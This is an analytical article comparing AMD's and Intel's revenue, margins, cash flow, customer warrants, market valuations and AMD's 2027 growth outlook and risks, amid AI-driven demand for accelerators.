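Looking only at the past year makes the reversal seem more recent than it was. The companies' annual reports give the following revenue, in billions of dollars:

| Year | AMD | Intel | Intel's lead | Intel's revenue as a multiple of AMD's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4.0 | 55.4 | 51.4 | 13.9 |
| 2016 | 4.3 | 59.4 | 55.1 | 13.8 |
| 2017 | 5.3 | 62.8 | 57.5 | 11.8 |
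| 2018 | 6.5 | 70.8 | 64.3 | 10.9 |
| 2019 | 6.7 | 72.0 | 65.3 | 10.7 |
| 2020 | 9.8 | 77.9 | 68.1 | 8.0 |
| 2021 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 62.6 | 4.8 |
| 2022 | 23.6 | 63.1 | 39.5 | 2.7 |
| 2023 | 22.7 | 54.2 | 31.5 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | 25.8 | 53.1 | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| 2025 | 34.6 | 52.9 | 18.3 | 1.5 |

Intel's revenue lead over AMD grew in the early years of AMD's recovery, peaking at $68.1 billion in 2020. AMD's revenue more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, but this added only $5.8 billion, while Intel added $22.5 billion.

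By 2023 Intel's revenue lead over AMD had fallen by more than half, to $31.5 billion. AMD's accelerators contributed almost nothing to this, bringing in only about $0.6 billion that year. Intel's decline accounts for $23.7 billion of the change and AMD's growth for $12.9 billion. Roughly a quarter of the change came from buying and selling businesses, mainly AMD's purchase of Xilinx and Intel's sale of its memory business. AI demand may have contributed a little in 2023 by diverting customers' budgets from Intel's CPUs to Nvidia's GPUs, but Intel's revenue had already dropped by $16 billion in 2022, before the AI boom began.

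From 2023 to 2025, Intel's revenue lead over AMD shrank by another $13.2 billion, almost entirely because AMD grew. Accelerators, whose sales first became large in 2024, added about $6.4 billion to AMD's annual revenue, based on the analysts' estimate of $7.0 billion in accelerator sales for 2025. PC processors added almost as much, about $6 billion, with sales more than doubling from their 2023 low. Server CPUs added nearly $4 billion, while lower sales of console and programmable chips reduced revenue by about $4 billion.

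To compare these years with the latest forecasts, it helps to use quarterly averages. Intel led by $17.0 billion a quarter in 2020 and $7.9 billion in 2023, and it is now forecast to trail by $1.5 billion:

| Period | AMD's gain on Intel per quarter ($ billion) | Share of the total | Contribution of accelerators ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2023 | 9.1 | 49% | about 0.1 |
| 2023 to Q4 2026 | 9.4 | 51% | 6.0 to 7.1 |
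| **Total** | **18.5** | **100%** | **about 6 to 7** |

Accelerators therefore account for 64% to 75% of AMD's gain since 2023, and a third to two-fifths of its gain since 2020. These shares would be lower if based on the 2026 average, because the last period ends in a single, unusually good quarter for AMD.

The answer also depends on the starting year. Measured in dollars from 2015, when Intel's lead was smaller than in 2020, only about 35% of the reversal had happened by 2023. In relative terms, more of the reversal had happened by then. The forecasts put the ratio of AMD's revenue to Intel's at about 15 times its 2015 level. By 2023 the ratio had risen 5.8-fold, leaving a further 2.6-fold increase to reach the forecast level.

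That last increase would have been very hard to achieve without accelerators. If AMD had not sold them and its other businesses had grown exactly as they did, it would have forecast at most $10.9 billion, still almost twice its average quarterly revenue in 2023. That would be about 70% of Intel's forecast revenue. In 2015, AMD's revenue was 7% of Intel's.

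## Does higher revenue make AMD the stronger company?

Higher revenue doesn't by itself make AMD stronger, because revenue leaves out costs. In the third quarter of 2026 Intel sold $3.1 billion more than AMD, but AMD made more operating profit. In the fourth quarter AMD's lead in profit should be much larger than its lead in revenue. Intel's operations still bring in more cash than AMD's, but Intel spends nearly all of it on factories. AMD has also promised two of its largest customers shares that could amount to a sixth of the company.

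### Profit and cash in the third quarter

Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of production, research, marketing and administration. Net income also accounts for interest, taxes, and gains or losses on investments. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its spending on buildings and equipment.

Most of the figures below come from Blackwood. Those marked "about" are estimates.

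| Third quarter of 2026 ($ billion unless marked %) | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| Gross margin, GAAP | 54% | 43% |
| Gross margin, adjusted | 56% | about 44% |
| Operating profit, GAAP | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Operating profit, adjusted | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Net income, GAAP | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Net income, adjusted | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Cash from operations | about 1 | 5.1 |
| Free cash flow | about 0.5 | about 0 |

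Intel led on only one measure of profit, GAAP net income. This was $0.8 billion higher than its operating profit, even after tax, so Intel must have had large gains outside its ordinary business. Its adjusted figure excludes such gains, so it is lower.

AMD's GAAP net income was low because of a $1.1 billion loss on the warrants it has given OpenAI and Meta, but that loss did not affect operating profit. Employee stock pay and the write-down of acquired assets cost $1.05 billion in the second quarter, which explains almost all of the $1.09 billion difference between AMD's GAAP and adjusted operating profits. Subtracting the warrant loss from AMD's operating profit leaves $1.7 billion, so investment gains or tax benefits must have added at least $0.7 billion to net income.

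GAAP operating profit is probably the fairest single measure here. It leaves out the warrant loss and both companies' investment gains, but it still counts stock pay, which is a real cost to shareholders. AMD's operating profit was 21% of its revenue, and Intel's was 15%.

AMD also made more operating profit than Intel a year earlier, earning $1.3 billion on $9.2 billion of revenue while Intel earned about $0.7 billion on $13.7 billion. AMD's lead then fell from about $0.6 billion to $0.3 billion as Intel sold more server processors at higher prices.

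For the fourth quarter, however, AMD forecasts a higher adjusted gross margin than Intel. Eastmoney gives AMD's forecast as about 55%, and Blackwood gives Intel's as 38%.

| Forecast for Q4 2026 | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, midpoint ($ billion) | 17.0 | 15.5 |
| Adjusted gross margin | about 55% | 38% |
| Adjusted gross profit ($ billion) | 9.4 | 5.9 |

AMD would have $3.5 billion more gross profit than Intel, more than twice its $1.5 billion lead in revenue. If AMD's other operating costs rose by 10% from the third quarter and Intel's stayed level, AMD's adjusted operating profit would be about $5.4 billion and Intel's about $1.9 billion.

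### Why a dollar of revenue is worth more to AMD

Intel's margins change more with sales than AMD's do, because Intel's factories cost about the same whether or not they are busy, while AMD can order fewer wafers from TSMC when sales fall.

Suppose two companies sell chips for $100 each. One pays a foundry $45 per chip. The other spends $20 per chip on materials and $2,500 a quarter on its factory.

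| Chips sold | Gross profit using a foundry | Gross profit with a factory |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $4,400 | $3,900 |
| 100 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| 120 | $6,600 | $7,100 |

The factory owner does worse in a slump and better in a boom. Intel's forecast is worse than the slump in this example. It expects revenue to fall by $1.0 billion from the third quarter, but its GAAP margin forecast of 37.1% implies that gross profit will fall by about $1.35 billion, which means production costs would rise. The explosion in Israel probably explains some of this, since wages and depreciation continue while a factory is closed.

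AMD is less flexible than the example suggests. At the end of June, it had $30.3 billion of purchase commitments that it could not cancel without large penalties, according to AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2026). These commitments cover wafers, substrates, other components, software and rented computing capacity. If demand collapsed, AMD would still have to pay for many of the chips.

Intel's factories add very little to its revenue. Of Intel Foundry's $6.7 billion in third-quarter revenue, $6.3 billion was internal sales that cancel out in Intel's total, leaving about $0.4 billion from outside customers. If Intel split its factories from its products, the two companies would report a combined $22.8 billion or so without selling more chips. The product company would still have about $16 billion, so a split would hardly change the comparison with AMD.

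Intel's internal sales help show where the company is weak. Its product groups pay its foundry roughly market prices, so their margins can be compared with AMD's. In the second quarter, Intel's Data Center and AI segment had an operating margin of 40%, against 31% for AMD's Data Center segment. Intel's server business is therefore at least as profitable as AMD's data-center business, which also has to pay for developing accelerators. Intel's overall margin is far below AMD's because of the cost of its factories.

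AMD's revenue is also an imperfect measure of its strength, because it includes memory and other parts that AMD buys and resells. Suppose the memory in each accelerator became $3,000 more expensive and AMD raised its price by the same amount. Revenue from a 72-accelerator Helios rack would rise by $216,000, but AMD's gross profit would stay the same. A 55% gross margin on $2.2 million of accelerators would fall to 50%.

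AMD's forecast suggests that its added sales will be very profitable, but less so than its existing ones. The company expects $3.6 billion more revenue than in the third quarter but only about $1.9 billion more gross profit, or roughly 51 cents for each added dollar of revenue. Its third-quarter average was 56 cents.

### Why AMD's free cash flow fell

AMD's free cash flow fell by almost two-thirds in the third quarter, according to Dina, although profit rose sharply. A VectorShift summary gives the year-earlier cash flow as a record $1.5 billion, so this year's figure was probably a little over $0.5 billion.

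The main reason seems to be inventory, which rose from $8.5 billion in June to $11.5 billion in September. Without that $3.0 billion increase, AMD's free cash flow would have been about $3.5 billion. Eastmoney reports that AMD built up the inventory for its data-center business, and that further stockpiling and capital spending will continue to use cash. Because AMD pays for these supplies months before its customers pay for finished systems, fast growth uses cash even when every sale is profitable.

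AMD's inventory has grown only slightly faster than its expected sales, so the increase doesn't appear to be a sign that AMD can't sell what it makes. Its forecast implies that it will spend about $7.7 billion making the products it sells in the fourth quarter, so its $11.5 billion of inventory is enough for about 1.5 quarters at that rate. In June its inventory was enough for about 1.4 quarters at the third quarter's rate.

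AMD's inventory would become a problem if Helios shipments fell well short of the forecast. AMD releases new accelerators about once a year, and older ones lose value quickly, so it would risk another write-off like the one on its MI308 chips in 2025.

Intel's operations brought in $5.1 billion of cash, much more than AMD's, but Intel plans to spend more than $20 billion on plant and equipment in 2026. A quarter of that amount would have used up all the cash from its operations, so neither company had much left over. Intel was paying for factories that should last for years, while AMD was mostly paying for chips it hopes to sell within months.

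AMD could afford this. At the end of June it had $13.1 billion in cash and short-term investments, about four times its debt.

### The warrants for OpenAI and Meta

AMD gave warrants to OpenAI in October 2025 and to Meta in February 2026 as part of their supply agreements. Each warrant lets the customer buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI's warrant expires in October 2030 and Meta's in February 2031.

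The customers earn the shares in stages as they buy Instinct accelerators, either directly or through authorized third parties. AMD's share price must also reach certain targets. For the last part of Meta's warrant, AMD (2026) set the target at $600. A customer must then meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can use the warrant. Neither customer had earned any shares by 26 September, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026).

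AMD's shares rose above $600 at one point in 2026, as Insider Monkey reported in *AMD Crossed $600, So Does Meta Get 160 Million AMD Shares*. That price alone did not entitle Meta to the 160 million shares, because Meta also has to buy AMD's accelerators.

US accounting rules generally treat shares given to a customer as a discount. The seller values the shares as of the day it grants them and subtracts that value from revenue as the customer makes the purchases that earn them. If the shares later become more valuable, the seller records the increase as a loss separate from revenue.

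In a simplified example, a customer earns one share by paying $1,000 for hardware. The share was worth $200 when AMD granted the warrant and $484 at the end of the quarter.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash from the customer | $1,000 |
| Discount, at the share's original value | $200 |
| Revenue | $800 |
| Loss from the share's later rise | $284 |

AMD receives $1,000 in cash whatever happens to its share price. If the price fell to $454 in the next quarter, AMD would record a gain of $30. It has to keep revaluing the warrants this way until they qualify as equity.

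The discount can distort revenue badly. The fuel-cell maker Plug Power reported negative revenue for the last quarter of 2020, largely because of warrants it had given its customers. Any such discount should already have been deducted from the revenue AMD reports and forecasts, so there is no need to subtract it again when comparing AMD with Intel.

The warrants did not affect AMD's accounts in the first half of 2026, because OpenAI and Meta had not yet begun the purchases that count toward them. The first MI450 shipments triggered the third-quarter loss of $1,097 million, or 66 cents a share. Colliander (2026), in *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*, reports that AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, expects the quarterly revaluations to grow. Their size depends mainly on AMD's share price, so a rise in the share price will lower GAAP profit.

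The $1.1 billion loss used no cash, and AMD leaves it out of its adjusted profit. The warrants still come at a cost to AMD's other shareholders. If OpenAI and Meta earned all 320 million shares, they would own about 16% of AMD. They would pay $3.2 million for shares worth $155 billion at the 3 November closing price of $484.

That is a lot compared with what the customers are buying. Meta could spend up to $60 billion on AMD's chips over five years, according to a Reuters report that Colliander cites. Meta's 160 million AMD shares would be worth $77 billion at $484 each, which is more than the chips. The shares were worth less when AMD made the deal. AMD bought back its own stock for about $200 a share in the first quarter of 2026, and at that price Meta's shares would have been worth $32 billion, still about half the price of the chips. Their accounting value would have been lower because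 AMD might never reach the share price targets.

The share-price targets give other shareholders some protection. Meta can earn its last shares only if AMD's share price reaches $600, which would triple the money of anyone who bought at $200. But the price can rise because AMD sells more server processors, or because investors are enthusiastic about AI in general. Shareholders would then be rewarding OpenAI and Meta for gains those companies did little to cause.

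### Is AMD financing its own customers?

Critics of the AI boom call this sort of arrangement circular, because the same companies are one another's customers, suppliers and investors. If AMD invests $1 billion in a company that then spends $1 billion on AMD's accelerators, AMD records $1 billion of revenue even though it supplied the money. The sale is genuine, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a sale to a customer that got the money elsewhere. If the customer failed, AMD would lose both its investment and the customer's future orders.

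On 27 October, a week before it published its revenue forecast, AMD said it would invest $1 billion in Meta. The investment was part of a $35 billion share sale to pay for Meta's AI spending, according to *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026). Nvidia promised $3 billion. Investors asked for about five times as many common shares as Meta was offering, so Meta could easily have raised the money without AMD. The investment is therefore weak evidence that AMD has to fund its customers to win sales.

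AMD's other commitments matter more:

- After June it agreed to invest up to $5.0 billion by the end of 2028, subject to certain conditions. This probably includes a promised investment in Anthropic, which agreed to buy AMD's accelerators that summer.
- It has guaranteed data-center leases for some of its business partners. If they all defaulted, AMD could owe up to $4.1 billion.
- It rents computing capacity from cloud companies for several years at a time, and expects to use it or pass it on to others. Cloud companies are also among its main customers.

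Even so, $5.0 billion over more than two years is small compared with the about $52 billion of revenue AMD expects in 2026 alone, so direct investment can't account for much of its growth. The warrants could provide far more, because a customer that earned shares could sell them to pay for accelerators. This matters less for Meta, which has a large and profitable advertising business, than for OpenAI, which relies on outside funding to build its data centers.

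Other chip companies have made similar deals. Colliander reports that Cerebras gave OpenAI warrants in return for a $20 billion commitment, and that Marvell gave Google the right to buy $12.2 billion of its shares.

AMD says the warrants give both sides a reason to make the partnership work. When AMD (2026) announced the Meta agreement, Hu said the company had issued the warrant to "strategically align the interests of both companies". This is reasonable, since a customer that owns AMD shares has a reason to help fix AMD's software and to keep buying. But it doesn't show how many accelerators Meta would have bought at the same price without the warrant.

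Bob O'Donnell, an analyst at Technalysis Research, told Reuters that the incentives probably mattered for some of the sales, but customers' need for a serious alternative to Nvidia mattered more. AMD's other sales support this view. Microsoft and Oracle are also installing Helios racks, and AMD has announced no warrants for either company. Revenue from AMD's server processors, which customers buy without receiving shares, more than doubled in a year.

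### What investors think the companies are worth

AMD had 1.63 billion shares in July, so at $484 each its market value was about $790 billion on 3 November. Intel's profit per share implies that it had about 5.5 billion shares. Its share price fell sharply after its forecast and closed at $65.76 on 30 October, which made Intel worth about $360 billion.

Investors valued AMD at more than twice as much as Intel, although Intel had higher revenue in every quarter the two companies had reported. They were paying mostly for expected growth. AMD's market value was about 57 times its annualized adjusted net income for the third quarter, compared with about 32 times for Intel.

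Intel looks more expensive than AMD relative to fourth-quarter profit forecasts. It expects an adjusted profit of 25 cents a share, or $1.00 at an annual rate, which puts its share price at about 66 times earnings. If AMD made the $5.4 billion of adjusted operating profit estimated above and paid tax at about its third-quarter rate, it would be valued at about 40 times earnings. Investors in Intel seem to be counting on profits well above what it expects to make during the PC slump.

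These values change much faster than the businesses do. *AMD (NASDAQ: AMD) Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion* (Scott, 2026) values each customer's 160 million warrant shares at $72.6 billion as of 24 November. That implies a share price of about $454 and a market value of about $740 billion for AMD, roughly $50 billion below its value three weeks earlier.

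## What could extend or end AMD's lead?

AMD expects its revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027, to about $94 billion. Intel would have to grow by more than half to reach that figure, so AMD could fall well short of its target and still lead over the full year. The main threat to the lead is that a few AI companies may be unable to pay for, house or power the accelerators they plan to buy. Intel has several ways to grow, but only its server processors are likely to add much revenue in 2027.

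### AMD's outlook for 2027

EconoTimes' *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (2026) reports that Lisa Su expects revenue from server CPUs to roughly double and data-center AI revenue to more than double. Data centers would then provide over 80% of AMD's sales. According to Eastmoney, as recently as August AMD had expected server revenue to grow by just over 70%. AMD raised the figure because customers had expanded their plans and it had secured more supply.

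AMD is on course for $52.2 billion of revenue in 2026. Growth of 80% in 2027 would bring that to $94 billion, an average of $23.5 billion a quarter. AMD already forecasts $17.0 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, so it would need to grow by only about 13% each quarter to reach that total. It grew by 13% and 16% in the last two quarters and expects 27% in the current one.

AMD hasn't forecast individual quarters. The table shows one path that fits its outlook, with steady growth in accelerators and server CPUs and slightly lower sales of everything else. The split for the fourth quarter of 2026 is an estimate.

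| $ billion | Accelerators | Server CPUs | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | 6.5 | 5.7 | 4.8 | 17.0 |
| Q1 2027 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 19.0 |
| Q2 2027 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 4.6 | 21.8 |
| Q3 2027 | 11.2 | 9.0 | 4.6 | 24.8 |
| Q4 2027 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 28.6 |
| **2027** | **41.9** | **33.9** | **18.4** | **94.2** |

AMD's customers plan to deploy about 3 GW of its accelerators in 2027. At 3 kilowatts each, that is a million accelerators, or nearly 14,000 Helios racks. Revenue of $41.9 billion from 3 GW would be $14 billion per gigawatt, which is plausible but fairly high. At the $10.3 billion per gigawatt implied by analysts' average accelerator price, AMD's total revenue would be about $83 billion. To reach $94 billion, AMD would probably have to sell many complete racks, charge more per accelerator, or ship equipment in late 2027 for sites that open in 2028.

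Intel's 2026 revenue should be about $60 billion, so it would have to grow by roughly 55% to reach $94 billion. Even in 2021, its record year, Intel averaged less than $20 billion a quarter. If its PC revenue stayed at about $6.5 billion a quarter and its smaller businesses didn't grow, its data-center revenue would have to average about $16 billion a quarter, twice what its forecast implies for the end of 2026.

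Analysts have recently underestimated AMD's sales. They expected third-quarter revenue of $12.6 billion before AMD forecast $13.0 billion in August, according to S&P Global (2026). AMD then reported $13.4 billion. For the fourth quarter, they expected $16.2 billion, and AMD forecast $17.0 billion. But they overestimated AMD's third-quarter free cash flow, which was $554 million against an expected $1.97 billion, according to 金融界's *AMD强势安抚华尔街AI焦虑* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Published averages of analysts' estimates for Intel's fourth-quarter revenue range from $15.61 billion, according to Martin, to about $17 billion, all above the $15.5 billion midpoint of Intel's forecast.

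### A few large customers, and how they will pay

Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle are the first customers for Helios and will probably buy most of the accelerators AMD sells in 2027. In August, AMD's shares fell nearly 9% in after-hours trading despite good results, and Foreign Policy Journal attributed the drop to investors' concern that AMD depends on so few customers.

Those customers will have to spend far more than AMD receives. Estimates put the full cost of an AI data center, including the building and power equipment, at about $35 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so 3 GW would cost $105 billion to $180 billion. Meta and Microsoft can pay for much of their share from profitable businesses, but Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centers, and OpenAI and Anthropic depend on outside investors.

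AMD itself is one of those investors. Wheatley reports that AMD has committed $5 billion to Anthropic, which published the prospectus for its stock market listing in late October. At $14 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion would buy about a third of a gigawatt of AMD hardware. A successful listing would make Anthropic less dependent on such deals, but if the listing goes poorly, the company could find it harder to take all of its planned 2 GW.

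### Why AI chip shares fell in October

Share prices fell sharply that autumn because investors doubted that AI companies could earn enough to justify their spending. AsiaOne's *AMD plans to substantially increase chip supply in 2027, CEO says* (2026) reported in early October that AMD's market value had recently passed $1 trillion. By 3 November it had fallen to about $790 billion.

The worries built up over several weeks. Felix's *Cashing Out on Chips* (2026), an article in a London student newspaper, traces the decline to a disappointing revenue outlook from OpenAI and adds that higher borrowing costs hurt a heavily indebted industry. On 13 October, Rao (2026), in *Tech stocks slide as investors fret AI overspending*, reported a sharp fall in South Korea's stock market, which depends heavily on the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Holloway (2026), in *Chip Stocks' Losing-Streak Claims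 Diverge as SOXX Slides 11.6%*, reported that investors also worried about the credit of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power.

The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies, fell 6.7% on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) also reports that Meta had raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion. So one of AMD's largest customers was planning to buy more equipment while investors were selling chip shares.

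Intel's forecast caused another fall in AMD's shares, which dropped nearly 10% on the morning of 30 October. Morningstar's *Semiconductor Stocks Fall as Intel Earnings Trigger Broad Tech Selloff* (2026) also attributes the drop to disappointing earnings at Amazon. AMD's own forecast brought only a brief recovery. On 5 November the chip index fell 12.25%, its largest one-day drop since March 2020, and AMD fell 17.3%. International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026) says investors were reassessing the AI spending boom after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

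Falling share prices could reduce later orders, because customers that pay for data centers by selling shares would have to sell more of them to raise the same amount. Lenders may also ask for higher interest. A lower AMD share price makes the customer warrants worth less too, and leaves the stock further from the $600 it must reach for Meta to earn its last shares. Falling share prices don't cancel existing orders, though, and AMD raised its outlook for 2027 during this slump.

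### Power and buildings

When an analyst asked whether customers would have the land and financing for 3 GW in 2027, Su said AMD had planned the increase with them and had good visibility into their land, power and buildings. "We know where the GPUs are going," she said, according to Kovar. That is more reassuring than a general statement about demand, because customers have to choose sites and secure power long before the racks arrive. But Kovar doesn't quote her on financing.

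AMD can't control whether the sites open on time. A building without its grid connection or cooling system can't use liquid-cooled racks, and few older data centers could take them instead. The customer might still accept the racks and store them, and AMD could then record the sale on time. More likely, the customer would ask AMD to delay delivery, because accelerators lose value in storage.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

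Su said in Taipei on 6 October that AMD would substantially increase its chip supply in 2027. A month later she said AMD had worked to secure the components for this, but acknowledged that demand still exceeded supply and that prices were rising for parts other than memory, according to 郑 (2026), *AMD强劲财报刺激盘后股价大涨，预计明年营收增超80%*.

High-bandwidth memory may be the hardest component for AMD to get. The memory for a million MI455X accelerators would use about as much wafer capacity as the ordinary memory in 81 million laptops, which is more than the number of PCs shipped in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia and the companies that design their own accelerators need the same kind of memory, so AMD can't count on buying more at short notice.

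A shortage of ordinary memory could also limit AMD's CPU sales, since servers need it to run. AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, said some memory suppliers expect shortages to last through 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026). Intel has the same problem, so a shortage would slow both companies and do less to change which has higher revenue.

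A shortage of one part could also delay a whole rack. If AMD had 72 accelerators but too few network switches, it might have to hold $2.2 million of accelerators in inventory until more switches arrived. According to 金融界, customers' testing and acceptance of finished systems can also delay revenue.

### What a one-quarter delay would cost

The path to $94 billion allows a rough estimate of the revenue AMD would lose to a delay. Suppose a shortage of high-bandwidth memory keeps accelerator sales flat for one quarter, after which they grow as planned but a quarter late. Accelerator sales would stay at $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2027, the same as at the end of 2026, and would not reach $13.5 billion until early 2028. AMD's 2027 revenue would be $7.0 billion lower than planned.

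| Delay of one quarter | Lost from 2027 ($ billion) | 2027 revenue ($ billion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 94 | 80% |
| A customer buying a third of the accelerators skips a quarter, and its later deliveries all move back | 4.5 | 90 | 72% |
| New data centers open late | 7.0 | 87 | 67% |
| High-bandwidth memory or accelerator packaging | 7.0 | 87 | 67% |
| TSMC's 2 nm wafers | up to 11.8 | 82 | 58% |

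A wafer delay would cost AMD the most because it would affect both Venice CPUs and the newest accelerators. AMD would lose less than $11.8 billion, since it could keep selling Turin processors, which use older processes. A substrate shortage could also limit both product lines.

In every case AMD would still have far more revenue than Intel over the year, but it could lose its lead in a single quarter. If one customer that bought a third of the accelerators took none in the first quarter of 2027, AMD's revenue would be about $16.4 billion, still above the $15.5 billion Intel expects for the fourth quarter of 2026. If two such customers took none, AMD's revenue would be $13.8 billion, and Intel would probably have more revenue that quarter.

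These delays push sales into 2028 but do not cancel them. If a customer ran out of money, however, AMD might have to sell the accelerators to someone else at a lower price.

### Nvidia's newest racks

Helios removed AMD's main disadvantage against Nvidia's previous racks, but Nvidia has a newer rack, Vera Rubin. It also links 72 accelerators, each with 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, for a total of about 21 terabytes. Helios has about 31 terabytes, so it can hold larger models or handle more conversations at once. Memory speeds are close, with 22 terabytes per second announced by Nvidia for each Rubin accelerator and about 20 for AMD's MI455X, although AMD claims its memory is faster.

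Nvidia still sells far more racks than AMD, so its customers have already found and fixed more of the faults that appear when thousands of accelerators run together. Nvidia also has more money to reserve memory and packaging capacity. In 2025 it announced a larger system, Rubin Ultra, for the second half of 2027. AMD also plans to launch its next accelerators, the MI500 series, in 2027. Eastmoney reports that AMD is tuning them with several leading AI companies for installations of more than a gigawatt. A launch late in the year would add little to 2027 revenue, and customers might delay buying MI450 accelerators if they expected much better ones within months.

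AMD can stay ahead of Intel without beating Nvidia. AMD accelerator sales of $41.9 billion in 2027 would be only about 40% of the data-center revenue Nvidia reported for a single quarter of 2026. Large buyers also have a reason to keep buying from AMD even when Nvidia's product is somewhat better, because having a second supplier helps them negotiate prices. The danger for AMD would be a large fall in demand that left Nvidia with spare accelerators. Nvidia could then cut its prices, and customers would have less need for a second supplier.

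### Chips that customers design themselves

Custom accelerators may threaten AMD more than Nvidia does, because they appeal to the same few customers as AMD's accelerators. Meta and Microsoft design their own, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's as well as GPUs. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom, which helps other companies develop chips, agreed to deploy 10 GW of accelerators designed by OpenAI by the end of 2029. That is more than the 6 GW OpenAI plans to buy from AMD.

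A company that designs its own chip avoids paying much of the supplier's profit. At a price of $30,900 and a 55% gross margin, AMD makes about $17,000 on each accelerator. A company that needed 100,000 accelerators could save up to $1.7 billion by designing its own, minus what it paid a partner such as Broadcom. The savings would easily cover a development cost of several hundred million dollars. A company that needed 5,000 would save at most $85 million, so it would do better to buy from AMD or Nvidia.

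But a custom chip takes two or three years to design, and AI models may change in the meantime in ways that make the chip a poor fit. According to Eastmoney, customers weigh cost against flexibility and how soon they can get a system running. Custom chips also need advanced packaging and usually high-bandwidth memory, so a customer can't avoid those shortages by designing its own.

When customers choose custom accelerators over AMD's, AMD can still sell the host CPUs, as it will for OpenAI's first custom systems. But at one CPU for every four accelerators, the CPUs bring in only about 8% as much revenue as AMD's own accelerators would. AMD is also buying Taalas, which designs specialized chips that answer requests very quickly. It expects to complete the purchase by the end of 2026 and then has to fit the technology into its products, so Taalas is unlikely to affect revenue much in 2027.

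### What Intel could add, and when

Intel's best chance of growth in 2027 is to make more of the Xeon processors that customers already want. Martin quotes Lip-Bu Tan as "disappointed" that Intel could not meet demand in the third quarter. Intel has the orders and the factory, so better yields on its Intel 3 process would add revenue within months, provided it could also get enough substrates.

Diamond Rapids, the next main Xeon, could also help Intel. Blackwood reports that Oracle plans to use it in its cloud. Intel designed it for the 18A process, which Intel also uses for PC chips, so weak PC sales could free capacity for it. But customers adopt new server processors slowly, so Diamond Rapids will probably matter more in 2028 than in 2027. Some of its sales will also replace sales of older Xeons.

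Intel's new data-center GPU, the D-Series (formerly Crescent Island), uses the kind of memory found in laptops and phones instead of high-bandwidth memory. This avoids the worst shortage but makes the chip much slower at reading a model's weights, so it suits smaller models and customers who care most about cost. Intel has shown it can support an openly available Meta model on the GPU. Intel missed its $500 million sales target for Gaudi, so $1 billion in D-Series sales in 2027 would be a good result.

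Custom chips are a more dependable source of growth because Intel already sells them and its custom-chip revenue more than doubled in a year. If that revenue is now $600 million a quarter, doubling it again would add about $2.4 billion a year.

Outside foundry customers will take longer. According to Martin, Tan said Intel was working with "a couple of highly strategic customers", whom he would not name, and was increasingly confident that others would want 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. In October, Intel released version 0.9 of the design kit for its later 14A process. The kit contains the rules and models engineers need to design a chip for the process. Even a customer that started work immediately would need a year or more to finish its design, and then months for testing and production.

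| Source of growth | Could it add revenue in 2027? |
|---|---|
| More Xeon 6 and Xeon 6+ processors | Yes, and probably the most |
| Custom chips | Yes, perhaps a few billion dollars |
| Diamond Rapids | Some, depending on when it ships in volume |
| D-Series GPU | A little |
| Outside customers for 18A-P | Late in the year at the earliest |
| Outside customers for 14A | No, probably 2028 or later |

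Intel sold shares in August to pay for more capacity. Blackwood gives the amount as $23 billion and Martin as $20 billion. Both may be right, because banks that handle such sales usually have an option to buy up to 15% more shares, which would raise $20 billion to $23 billion. Either amount would cover about a year of Intel's planned spending on plant and equipment. The money is not revenue, and equipment ordered with it may take a year or more to produce chips for sale. Tan said Intel would use the money carefully, which is sensible because Intel built factories ahead of demand under its previous chief executive.

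If these efforts raised Intel's data-center revenue by half in 2027, from about $27 billion to $40 billion, and its PC sales stayed at their depressed level, Intel's total revenue would be about $70 billion. With server CPU revenue doubling as planned, AMD would fall behind Intel for the year only if its accelerators brought in less than about $4.5 billion a quarter, which is 30% below the level AMD expects at the end of 2026.

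AMD's lead would be much more vulnerable if its CPU sales also stopped growing. It would then need about $7.3 billion of accelerator revenue a quarter to match Intel, slightly more than it expects now. Intel could move ahead if it fixed its shortages and won back server customers while AI companies cut their accelerator orders. A general fall in AI spending alone would be less likely to put Intel ahead, because it would also reduce demand for Xeons.
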